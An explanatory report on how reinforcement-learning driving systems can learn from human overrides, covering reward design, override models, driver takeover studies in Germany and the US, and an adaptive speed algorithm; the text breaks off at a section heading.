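# Learning from Human Interventions and Overrides in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving

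## What an override is and what a reward function leaves out

An override is any act by which a human stops, corrects or takes control from an automated driving system, such as pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pressing a stop button. Engineers and regulators also call this an "intervention" or "takeover". Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results, and researchers have used it to train driving programs, mostly in simulators. Overrides matter to this training because they are evidence of what the person in the car wanted, and because they change the drive, so the program no longer learns only from its own driving.

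### A legal stop that the driver cancels

A self-driving car is following a delivery van through a town when the van slows to turn. The car holds its speed for a moment, then brakes hard and slows almost to a stop well short of the van. It has broken no law and endangered nobody. The driver, whose seat belt has just locked, presses the accelerator to cancel the braking.

The *state* is the situation at one moment as the car's computer represents it, here the car's speed, its gap to the van and its position in the lane. The *action* is what the car does next, here a hard press of the brake, and the *policy* is the rule the car uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward function* is the designer's rule for scoring each action in each state, perhaps with a small positive number for every metre of progress and a large negative number for a collision. An *episode* is one stretch of driving,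 from a start to a stopping condition such as arrival or a crash.

The car should not simply grab the largest reward at each instant, so the learner works with *value*, the total discounted reward it expects from a state onward:

V(s₀) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here E means the average over possible outcomes when the car follows its policy, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the same expected sum when the car takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards.

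The learner need not wait for the end of the drive to correct its estimates. The usual device, as Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out, is the temporal-difference error: the gap between the old estimate for a state and a fresh target, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. A small step toward that target, of size α, gives the update

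V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

In an invented example, the old estimate for the stop behind the van is 10, the reward for the step is 0.2, and the next state has an estimate of 10.5 because the risk of hitting the van has gone. With γ = 0.99 the target is 10.595, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to about 10.06, so the stop counts as better than expected. If the reward had included a penalty of 1 for the jolt, the target would have been 9.595 and the estimate would have fallen. The only evidence of the missing penalty is that the driver pressed the accelerator. A penalty that the human feels but the designed reward omits is called a *hidden cost*.

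### Why comfort goes missing

A reward function gives no weight to outcomes it leaves out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that if the reward includes progress but ignores the passengers' experience, the learned behaviour may show high acceleration and high jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Some published driving rewards do leave out comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and finds nine papers with no comfort term. Delavari and colleagues surveyed about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. They list about seventy with a collision term, about twenty that penalize abrupt or large steering commands, five with a term for braking and four that penalize jerk.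 So where rewards do include comfort, it mostly means smooth steering, which would not have helped the driver behind the van.

One obstacle to adding a comfort term to the reward is that nobody has a usable definition of comfort. The industry standard for ride comfort measures vibration that reaches the spine, and its results depend on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height. Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical for cars that sometimes drive empty and often change passengers. The best definition they found covers right of way and both longitudinal and lateral acceleration and jerk, but none of the rewards they reviewed includes all of these. Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) had already remarked in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* that comfort is hard to define, citing experiments on Japanese highways in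 which a single jerk-minimising curve failed to reproduce how people change lanes.

Designers do write comfort terms by hand. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car-following part of the comfort mode is

2 · f(time to collision) + 1.5 · f(headway) − jerk²

where headway is the gap to the vehicle in front. This is a sensible formula and it would still miss part of the harsh stop. A car that brakes hard at a constant rate has no jerk at all between the moment the braking sets in and the moment it lets go. Penalising hard braking directly would catch it, and two of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed do so, but the reviewers warn that such a penalty can conflict with safety. Sometimes the car ought to brake hard.

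A passenger's feeling of safety is even harder to capture in a reward function. Knox and colleagues describe passengers who become frightened when the driver brakes later than they would have, because for a moment they cannot tell whether the driver has seen the hazard. The ride is unpleasant even though the stop is perfectly safe. A reward term for time to collision might capture some of this, though it doesn't measure the passenger's doubt about the driver. Surveying passengers after every ride is a nuisance, and self-reports are biased. Knox and colleagues suggest observing what people do instead, such as whether they book the service again. An override is also something people do, and it has the advantage of being tied to a specific moment in the drive.

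Knox and colleagues say a driving reward ought to cover, among other things, the effects on people in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but the table of reward terms that Delavari and colleagues compiled has no row for courtesy. How much weight each group's interests should get varies with the manufacturer and the region. Even attributes that sound simple are hard to define. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, an afternoon in court or time in prison, and these have no common unit. If progress is measured by distance and every kilometre earns the same reward, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

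The designer must then combine the terms into one reward. Most of the rewards in the 2024 review simply add the terms, so a unit of comfort counts as much as a unit of safety. Others give each term a weight, usually set by hand. Ranking the objectives in strict order avoids weights, but it requires someone to tune thresholds and cannot treat two objectives as equally important. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that newer methods, which have a language model write the reward, still collapse many terms into one number and lose their order of priority.

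Reward coefficients vary a good deal between designs. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, the simple reward has a comfort coefficient of 0 and the complex one a coefficient of 0.05, against 3.0 for collisions. The ratio overstates the gap somewhat, since discomfort can be penalized at every step while a collision usually happens once. Small changes to a reward can have large effects on driving. Among the baselines in *DriveMind* (2025), a reward that consists only of a collision penalty tends to produce a car that stays still to avoid collisions. A reward built around smoothness produced comfortable but often overcautious driving, because the large safety penalties outweighed the other terms.

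Knox and colleagues found that the opposite error is common. They used nine published reward functions to compare an imaginary trip in which the car never leaves its parking space with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward. One of the nine was for a racing game, where preferring the crash is easier to justify. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked right.

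When a driver overrides the policy by pressing the accelerator, the reward may be missing a term, it may include the term with a bad weight, or the policy may be a poor solution to a good reward. The driver's action looks the same in all three cases.

### What an override tells the learner

An override carries several pieces of information, and methods differ in which of them they use.

The barest is that it happened at all. Somebody preferred taking over to leaving the car alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn this into a formula. Their human has an action in mind, a_h, and some expectation of what the robot is about to do, and intervenes with probability

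Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_robot)] − c )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and c stands for the effort of intervening. The expectation in the middle is the human's forecast, because a person who waits to see the robot's action has waited too long. A driver may therefore override a car that was about to do the right thing. The stakes enter too: people are quicker to stop a robot arm that swings toward a glass jar than one that swings toward a plastic jar.

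The timing of an override is also a clue, but it is hard to interpret. People need time to notice and react, so the action at the instant of the takeover is often not the one that provoked it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a convention from an earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, which labels states as "bad" from shortly before the override until shortly before the human hands back control. The length of these margins is a guess about human reaction times, and people may not be reacting to a single recent action at all. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 recorded steps. Relative to the best action available, the robot's momentary action was about as good when people took over as when they did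 not. The takeovers differed in that they followed a stretch in which the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. Drivers may well react to single moments more than these participants did, because a car closing on a van is frightening within a second, while a stalled robot arm is only annoying.

An override also includes the *corrective action*, which is what the human did with the controls. The driver behind the van pressed the accelerator, which shows that they wanted less braking, but only roughly how much less. Some methods treat corrections as expert demonstrations for the robot to copy. But in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, participants' corrections were worse, by the researchers' measure, than their own ordinary demonstrations of the task. Sometimes the person was just solving the problem another way, grasping an object from the left where the robot had learned to grasp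 from the right.

Most of the time nobody intervenes. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that this silence is also evidence, since a person who could have taken over and did not must have found the robot's behaviour good enough. In their model, the strength of that evidence depends on c. Silence means approval if taking over requires no effort, but if it requires a lot, a person may be quite irritated and still not intervene. In simulation, their method matched or beat every method it was compared with on a game and three robot-arm tasks, but a program generated the interventions using the same model that the method assumes, which favours the method. The model also doesn't account for a supervisor who is looking at a phone, which is common in a car and makes silence useless as evidence about the driving.

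### Who overrides, and what happens next

This report's word for whoever can override is *supervisor*, and supervisors differ in what they are there to do.

Safety drivers are there to prevent accidents during testing. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is a deactivation of the autonomous mode, a safety driver taking control, or both. Knox and colleagues point out that cautious safety drivers can worsen this figure while improving miles per collision, so a count of overrides partly measures how cautious the drivers are.

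A customer at the wheel has other concerns, such as being late or feeling sick. Since a software update in April 2026, Tesla has required customers to label each takeover as Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or to record a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. The labels therefore record discomfort as a separate reason for taking over. However, they are noisy, because some drivers admit to tapping any option to clear the screen.

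A passenger with only a stop button can object to the car's driving but cannot demonstrate anything better. Stopping the whole ride is a drastic way to complain about one jolt, so c is high in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, and silence is weak evidence that the passenger is content.

The fourth kind of supervisor is a program that stands in for a person. Much of the published research depends on such programs because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Their weakness is that someone has to decide when they intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with real people, then repeated the ranking with simulated supervisors. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced exactly the same ranking, while one that reacted to individual bad actions, a common choice in earlier work, matched it less closely. The study covered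 only six algorithms, and the tasks were again robot manipulation, but the result is a reason to be careful with any driving method that has been used only with programmed supervisors.

Overrides also differ in what happens afterward. The episode may end there, as a simulated drive ends at a collision or a timeout. The learner must then either count all later reward as zero (*termination*) or add its estimate of later reward from the state it reached (*truncation*). The human may instead drive for a while and then hand back control, which leaves a stretch of human driving in the middle of the record. Or the human's input may replace a single action while the system stays engaged, as when the driver's tap on the accelerator cancels the braking. In every case, the data omit what the car would have done without the override and how that would have turned out.

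### Inferring rewards, and learning from someone else's actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains observed behaviour. Its example is a car that must merge onto a crowded freeway and learns from recorded merges how typical drivers trade speed against safety. Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, and search for the weights. The answer is never unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and therefore fits any behaviour. The choice of features also limits what can be learned. From 90 demonstrations on a simulated three-lane highway, Sharifzadeh and colleagues recovered weights that produced a car which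 avoided every obstacle and wall, with jerk close to the human expert's. But their features were distance readings and they had fixed the acceleration at zero for simplicity, so no number of demonstrations could have taught the system about harsh braking.

Whether a learner can use an override depends partly on whose actions it can learn from. An *on-policy* method improves a policy using data that the same policy has just collected. Proximal Policy Optimization, the most popular on-policy method in driving research, collects a batch of driving data, makes a limited change to the policy, and then collects a new batch. An *off-policy* method can learn from actions that another policy chose. Deep Q-networks and Soft Actor-Critic, two common examples, keep past steps in a replay buffer and sample from it at random, regardless of who was driving. The driver, not the car's policy, chose to press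 the accelerator. An off-policy learner can store that action in the buffer like any other, while an on-policy learner has to leave it out or correct for its different source.

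## Why drivers override, and whether adapting to it satisfies them

A learner that records a driver pressing the accelerator still has to work out what the driver wanted, and few researchers have asked drivers directly. Most takeover studies examine cases in which the car asks a distracted human to take control. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) reports that on real roads, drivers take over unprompted far more often than at the car's request, and usually in less critical situations. It cites *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), among others.

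### Reasons drivers gave on their commutes

The most detailed answers come from Porsche. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving and their Effect on Driver Satisfaction*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) gave 26 company employees a Cayenne or a 911 for a week of commuting in southwestern Germany. They kept the data of 17 participants after discarding poor annotations and faulty recordings.

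The cars had a production assistance function that controls speed while the driver steers. It reads speed limits and the shape of the road from a map, checks the limits with a camera, slows for curves, turns and roundabouts, and follows the car ahead. It never plans a speed above the limit. It can't handle red lights or give-way situations, which lie outside its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions its makers built it for. Drivers could override it with either pedal or change its set speed with a lever, and the researchers counted both. After each override, the driver handed control back to the function and reported on a smartphone what they had done, where, why, and what they had wanted instead.

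The 17 drivers covered 4,334 km in 165 drives and produced 3,335 annotated interventions, one every 1.7 minutes. Some drivers had longer commutes or intervened more often, so the researchers calculated the share of each reason separately for each driver and then averaged those shares across the 17 drivers.

| Reason for the override | Share, averaged over drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Personal preference, total | 53.7% |
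| – speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| – speed before or in a curve, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| – when to speed up or slow down for a new limit | 10.3% |
| – strength of acceleration | 2.3% |
| – behaviour behind another car | 1.1% |
| System limits (traffic outside the design domain) | 27.7% |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Only the preference overrides are evidence about a missing or badly weighted reward term. The system-limit group consists mostly of drivers braking at give-way situations and red lights. About a ninth of it is drivers switching the function back on after a long stop, which doesn't indicate an objection to how the car drives. In the wrong-input group, the cause may be an error in the car's estimate of the state rather than a bad reward or a poor policy. In nearly half of the errors in following other cars, the function had failed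 to detect the vehicle ahead. In others, it had locked onto a car parked at the roadside. Changing the reward in response to these overrides would not correct the detection errors.

Preferences varied by situation and differed a good deal between drivers. At roundabouts, drivers mostly wanted to go faster. At turns, requests were split almost evenly, with 21.2% of the curve-and-junction category asking for less speed and 21.0% for more, so a single new turning speed for everyone would gain nothing. Two of the 17 drivers never raised the set speed above the legal limit, and only three ever used the lever to go below it. Six drivers accounted for over 80% of the cases in which someone wanted to slow down later for a lower limit. Some of the variation between drivers comes from their routes, because a driver whose commute has no sharp curves has no chance to request a different speed on them.

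Earlier studies had often assumed that drivers who override are dissatisfied, but Schwager and colleagues knew of none that had shown it. All 17 drivers in their study agreed that needing fewer interventions would make them more satisfied, and thirteen said they were satisfied with the function outside the situations where they had intervened. Drivers who intervened more often also tended to be less satisfied overall. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.60 between satisfaction and interventions per minute and −0.53 between satisfaction and interventions per drive, both statistically significant. The length of the commute made no difference.

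Schwager and colleagues go further and say that overrides inside the design domain hurt satisfaction much more than those outside it, perhaps because drivers forgive a system for failing at things it was never meant to do. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between overrides per minute and satisfaction is −0.53 inside the domain and −0.32 outside, and with 17 people the difference could easily be chance. The correlations don't show whether overriding lowers satisfaction or dissatisfied drivers override more. Drivers also had to dictate a note after every override, which may itself have made frequent overriding more annoying.

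### Takeovers on American roads

Studies that record ordinary driving without asking drivers for their reasons have produced different findings. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has for years recorded ordinary driving in cars with "level 2" systems, which control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Pnina Gershon led an MIT study of one such system, Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise. She told American Press for *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) that she had expected drivers to switch the system on when it was available and off when they left the highway, but they passed control back and forth. According to Schwager and colleagues, Gershon's team classified 428 complete disengagements from 14 drivers by the three levels of a standard model of driving: strategic (where to go), manoeuvre (which manoeuvre to make) and control (how to handle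 the pedals and wheel from moment to moment).

Yang and colleagues took 214 takeovers by eight Super Cruise drivers and 525 by eight Tesla Autopilot drivers from the same MIT programme. They grouped the takeovers by what the car did in the next ten seconds. The largest group for each system (143 for Super Cruise and 324 for Autopilot) happened at highway speed and led to no strong braking, acceleration or steering. In about 40% of these, the car reached an exit or a smaller road within a minute. Another group involved hard braking, and when the car in this group reached an exit, it did so after about 15 seconds on average. These drivers took over because of where they were going or because they saw slow traffic ahead, and the policy may have been driving well.

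The driver in the earlier example, who cancelled the braking behind the van, belongs to a smaller group. Yang and colleagues found 12 Super Cruise takeovers and 42 Autopilot takeovers in which the driver was moving slowly, close behind another vehicle, and accelerated strongly. Super Cruise had slowed the car by an average of 11.5 mph before these takeovers, compared with 3.1 mph before ordinary ones. The researchers interpret the takeovers in this group as responses to unwanted braking, which is plausible but rests on 12 events from six drivers. All 16 drivers in the study were men, and the researchers inferred their reasons from the recordings.

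Differences in road type and in what counts as a takeover may explain why preferences dominate in Germany and exits in America. Most of the Porsche driving was outside towns and off the motorway, while over 90% of the MIT takeovers happened on freeways or highways. Yang and colleagues also required ten seconds of automation followed by ten seconds of manual driving, which excludes the quick taps on the accelerator that make up much of the Porsche data. Researchers who count only full disengagements will mostly collect decisions about the trip and miss many complaints about comfort.

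Some reasons for overriding leave no trace in the sensor data. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's system for ordinary streets, and sorted their reasons into 35 kinds. The most common were that the car could not handle a situation or that the driver expected it to fail. But people also disengaged because a passenger was uncomfortable, because a driver behind them might get angry, or because they enjoyed driving. One interviewee switched the system off on seeing a woman with a dog at a corner, fearing she would see the car make a stupid turn. Another said that most of their disengagements came from worrying about how the car would make other drivers feel. Some people therefore override out of courtesy, which was not in the table of published reward terms. It is unclear how common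 this is, because Nordhoff counted reasons by searching the transcripts for key words close together, and the interviewees came from Tesla forums and social media.

### Overrides that push the car past the speed limit

Drivers in the Porsche study used many of their preference overrides to exceed the speed limit. On straight roads, they raised the set speed above the limit with the lever in 64.1% of these overrides, mostly by a little, and exceeded it with the accelerator in another 21.0%. Together these make up about 22% of all overrides in the study. In roughly another 7%, drivers began accelerating toward a higher limit before they reached the sign.

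The designers deliberately made the reward function enforce the speed limit, and the drivers disagreed. An inverse reinforcement learner that treats every override as a correction cannot distinguish this disagreement from a design oversight. It will infer that the reward gave too much weight to the speed limit and reduce that weight.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta used to roll slowly through stop signs, as many American drivers do, until the US road-safety regulator intervened and Tesla made the cars stop fully. Some of Nordhoff's interviewees were unhappy with the change. One found the driving less natural, and another was using the system less because the car now waited at empty junctions. A learner trained on those drivers' overrides would probably learn to roll through stop signs.

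A designer can put the speed limit outside the part that learns, as a hard constraint that overrides cannot change. This seems right for a car sold to the public, but a driver who wants to go 105 km/h in a 100 km/h zone will then keep pressing the accelerator, however well the car learns everything else. The driver may have a decent reason, such as a lorry close behind. The driver wants something the designer refused to provide, and the learning algorithm should not be used to settle that disagreement.

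### Late, missing and needless overrides

An override also depends on the state of the person who makes it, and people react late. In *Adaptive Driving Agent* (2020), Goldman, Harounian and colleagues had 30 people ride in a simulated taxi in San Francisco and use a tablet to ask for changes, such as a lower speed or a larger gap. Some comments about staged events, such as a jaywalker stepping out, came as late as seven seconds after the event. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 100 metres in that time. They therefore trained their program on windows of 5.5 seconds. Drivers can presumably press a pedal faster than passengers can enter a request on a tablet, but there is still a delay.

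People also override when they don't need to. Many of the taxi passengers asked the car to slow down when the jaywalker appeared, even though it had enough time to stop. Such an override is a better label for feeling unsafe than for danger. Nordhoff says that some Tesla disengagements may have been unnecessary. One driver's passenger thought the car would have made the turn, "but it looked scary". Other overrides are accidental. If the car jerks the steering wheel while the driver's hands are resting on it, their resistance can switch the system off. Among the Porsche commuters, 2.3% of interventions were unintentional.

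Overrides that drivers fail to make are harder to study because they leave no record. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), a study of 16 Tesla owners, drivers looked down and toward the centre console more often immediately after switching Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Inattention can increase with experience. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, ran a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Once used to the system, they were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

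The trial's paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, reports no such increase for adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance. Leaving the speed alone is therefore better evidence of approval when the driver is still steering than when the car does both. However, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, followed 120 drivers in its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* and found no relation between using the automation and doing other things at the wheel. A learner can try to correct statistically for missed overrides, but it needs some estimate of how often the driver was watching.

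Some of the strongest objections never enter the data because the driver stops using the system. One of Nordhoff's interviewees stopped using it for about a month after the car braked almost instantly from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather. Another was less likely to use it with family in the car because a sudden correction might upset them. The recorded drives therefore come disproportionately from people who tolerate the system and from trips without passengers who would mind it.

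Trust affects both whether drivers intervene and how forcefully. Researchers sometimes model the two separately because a driver who rarely touches a pedal may press it hard when he does. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of people who drive with partial automation, 76% said they disengage it when they do not trust it, and 68% said they do so when driving is fun. Only 22% said they disengage it when they notice themselves getting sleepy, which is arguably when their supervision is worth least. In simulator experiments by Qu, Zhou and colleagues, reported in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, trust rose during short-term use but had dropped after four months. If overrides fall during a car's first week, the car might have improved, or its driver might just have begun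 to trust it.

Drivers' familiarity with the system and the road also affects when they override. In pre-tests for the Porsche study, people new to the function used it cautiously and corrected it to suit their preferences only once they knew it. They were also more cautious on roads they did not know. Schwager and colleagues therefore recruited experienced users and had them drive their own commutes. This produces many preference overrides, but the counts are a poor guide to what newcomers would do. Some Tesla drivers took over sooner on unfamiliar roads because they had not seen how the system behaved there. An unfamiliar road can therefore reduce comfort overrides and increase safety overrides, even when the policy has not changed.

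### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A car could learn to copy its driver from a few weeks of recorded manual driving, with little need for overrides. Many personalization methods do roughly this, but it is disputed whether people want a car that drives as they do.

Schwager and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether drivers want an automated car to drive as they do. Basu and colleagues (2017) and Yusof and colleagues (2016) found that both aggressive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive car. Griesche and colleagues (2016) and Ma and Zhang (2021) found that people preferred a style closer to their own, so aggressive drivers wanted an aggressive car. The experiments are hard to compare. Basu's and Griesche's teams disagreed even though both used simulators, while Yusof's team put participants in a passenger seat. The studies also tested different traffic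 situations, and age may matter.

The two findings can be partly reconciled. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust towards Automated Vehicles* surveyed 204 people and found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones. But aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did. A person's own style can therefore shift the preference without reversing it. However, the survey measured trust in a described car, which is different from enjoying a ride in a real one.

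The Porsche commuters do not clearly support either view. They mostly asked for more speed, which is evidence against the idea that everyone wants a defensive car, at least when the starting point is a function that never exceeds the speed limit. But they were Porsche employees driving Porsches to work, so they probably drive less defensively than most people. Wanting the car to go a little faster also does not mean wanting it to drive exactly as they do.

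Letting people choose a driving style helps, but not enough to satisfy them. Goldman and colleagues grouped the settings that their first 30 participants had ended up with into three styles, from calm to sporty, and let 30 new participants pick one. The new participants still requested an average of 12.2 corrections over four short rides, down from about 21.

### Letting the car learn from the overrides

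Goldman and colleagues then let the program adapt during the ride. A neural network predicted when the passenger was about to complain. The program then looked up the nine most similar moments in its records and applied the correction that people had most often asked for. With 34 new participants, the average fell again, to 7.4 corrections. The program made 19.7 changes of its own per participant, and people did not object to 16.2 of them. The method counts those changes as accepted because it treats silence as comfort, both in training and in scoring.

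The Porsche group asked people directly whether they liked the adaptive driving function. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes an algorithm that changes the planned speed at particular places on a route. It adapts by location because an earlier analysis of the commuting data found that drivers consistently intervened at a few specific curves but not at similar ones. A method that learns one general weight for speed in curves cannot easily represent this pattern.

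The algorithm first assumes that the driver reacted late. Suppose a pedal override covers the positions d₀ to dₙ along the road. The algorithm moves each position dᵢ back to

dᵢ′ = dᵢ − α(dₙ − dᵢ), with α = 0.5

If the driver presses the accelerator at the 100-metre mark and releases it at 160, the end of the section stays at 160 metres and the start moves back by half the section's length, to 70 metres. The start can move back by at most the distance covered in three seconds, and the algorithm stretches the section less near sharp curves, for safety. It then adjusts the speeds so that the stretched section joins the rest of the drive without a sudden change in speed.

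Next it assumes that the driver overreacted, and takes the average of the planned speed and the driver's:

v_new(d) = ½ [ v_planned(d) + v_driver(d) ]

After some smoothing, this becomes the plan for the next drive. If the plan was 60 km/h and the driver went up to 80, the new plan is 70. If the driver pushes to 80 again, the next is 75. The process stops when the driver stops intervening, so the driver never has to state a preference, but this assumes that a driver who doesn't intervene is satisfied. The algorithm instead copies changes made with the lever as they are.

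Forty-three people drove the ordinary function and then the adaptive one in a moving simulator, each twice with interventions and once without. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 on a scale of 1 to 5. Thirty-four people rated the adaptive version higher and six rated it lower. Satisfaction with the speeds rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time under some intervention fell from 54.68% to 22.97%.

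Part of that last drop comes from how intervention time is counted. If a driver raises the set speed by 5 km/h, all the time driven with that offset counts as time under intervention. The ordinary function does not save the offset, so the driver enters it again on the next drive and it counts again. The adaptive function saves it, so only new inputs count. This accounts for the steepest fall, from 39.76% to 12.42% for lever changes. Saving a setting is useful, but it doesn't require inferring what the driver meant. The stretching and averaging apply only to the pedals, where time under intervention fell from 22.32% to 12.04%. The study did not compare the adaptive function with a car that replayed the driver's own speeds, so it cannot show how much those two steps contributed.

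The study has other limits. Everyone drove the ordinary function first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from, so they knew the simulator and the road better by the second half. They did not know which version was which, but the researchers had told them that the functions adjusted to drivers' preferences in some way, which may have made them look for an improvement. All of them worked for one company and regularly used driver assistance. The route was a single 4.5 km rural road that took three and a half minutes to drive, with no traffic situations outside the function's design domain. The researchers did not test whether the interventions would eventually fall to zero or whether drivers would still be pleased after a month.

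The adaptive car could also learn to exceed the speed limit, which the ordinary function never did, and the published algorithm does not cap speed at the legal limit. Some of the extra satisfaction may therefore come from letting people speed. The study does not separate this effect from the effects of better-timed braking or more comfortable curves.

Several participants preferred the adaptive car's speeds but still rated the ordinary function higher overall. They complained that they were not told why the car changed its speed. When the legal limit and the set speed both showed 70 km/h, the car might drive faster or slower because of something they had done on an earlier lap, and the display did not indicate this. They would have liked an icon or a line of text.

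The car also learned from accidental pedal presses, because it treated every press as a preference. The affected drivers found it irritating to train the unwanted behaviour away again. The problem would be larger on a real road, where drivers also brake for red lights and for cars the sensors have missed. The Porsche researchers propose to classify each override automatically by its reason, and to change the plan only where a driver has intervened consistently over several drives. Drivers would then have to repeat the same correction on each of those drives before the car adapted.

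## Inferring a driver's objectives from overrides

The adaptive function in the Porsche simulator study stores a new speed for one stretch of road, so a complaint about one roundabout does not change the car's speed at the next. To apply the complaint to places the driver has never been, a learner has to infer what the driver dislikes and how strongly. In practice, it estimates a cost function, a score that the car can compute anywhere and that rises with, for example, hard braking or a short gap to the vehicle ahead. The simplest case is ordinary driving, where there is no automation to override.

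### Costs from ordinary driving

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took 15 minutes of morning traffic from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They cut each vehicle's passage into 50 clips of five seconds and assumed that at the start of each clip the driver imagines several paths, scores them and follows one. Written as a cost, the score of a path ζ is

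C(ζ) = w₁φ₁(ζ) + w₂φ₂(ζ) + …

Each φ adds up one feature along the path. The features include speed, acceleration forwards and sideways, jerk, how close in time the vehicles ahead and behind are, and how much braking the manoeuvre would force on other drivers. Something the driver likes, such as speed, gets a negative weight. The driver picks a path with probability

P(ζ) = exp(−C(ζ)) / Σ exp(−C(ζ′))

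where the sum runs over about thirty candidate paths, which combine different speeds with the available lanes. Cheap paths are likely, but the driver sometimes takes a dearer one. The learner then looks for the weights that make the paths people really took as probable as possible. If its predicted paths contain more jerk than the human ones, it raises the cost of jerk, and it goes on adjusting until the averages roughly match. This is *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which copes with the fact that many rewards can explain the same behaviour by preferring the least committed distribution over paths that fits.

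Huang and colleagues tested the weights on held-out clips from 100 drivers. They measured the distance after five seconds between the driver's actual position and the closest of the model's three likeliest paths. This error averaged 2.07 metres with separate weights for each driver and 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everybody. Two standard traffic models had errors of 4.5 metres, but each made only one prediction, while the learned model made three. Removing the feature for other people's braking raised the error of the shared weights to 3.41 metres, which suggests that drivers care about courtesy, although published driving rewards mostly omit it.

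The recorded human paths are weaker evidence about comfort. They were too noisy to compare jerk, so the researchers replaced each one with a smooth curve that had the same start and end conditions, which removed any jolt in the middle of a clip. A more basic problem is that people rarely drive in ways they would object to as passengers. If a driver never brakes hard without reason, recordings of their driving can't show how much they would hate it. Overrides are useful here because they are reactions to driving that the person would not have done themselves.

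### Two options instead of thirty

A driver who supervises a car has two options at each moment: leave it alone or take over. Let x be the features of what the car is doing, so that leaving it alone costs w·x, the weighted sum of those features. Let b be the cost of taking over, which includes the effort. The choice rule for paths, applied to these two options, gives

P(override) = exp(−b) / (exp(−b) + exp(−w·x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − w·x))

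This is the logistic curve. When w·x equals b, the driver overrides half the time. The threshold b has the same function as the effort term c in the model of Korkmaz and Bıyık.

To fit the model, the learner writes yᵢ = 1 for an occasion with an override and yᵢ = 0 for one without, and maximizes the log-likelihood

log L = Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of an override on occasion i. The second term covers the occasions on which nothing happened, and the fit collapses without it. If the learner sees only overrides, its best explanation is a driver who always overrides, because it never pays for predicting an override that didn't come.

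The estimates depend partly on what counts as an occasion. A computer that samples a five-second stop ten times a second produces 50 rows of data, and the formula treats them as 50 independent decisions when the driver probably made one. This makes the estimates look far more certain than they are, so it is safer to count each stop once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods in robotics for treating each correction as independent, because a person often needs several connected corrections to fix a robot's behaviour. Discomfort may also build up over a drive, so that a driver overrides the fourth hard stop but not the first. A model that treats each occasion separately can't represent this.

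### Gentle and hard braking

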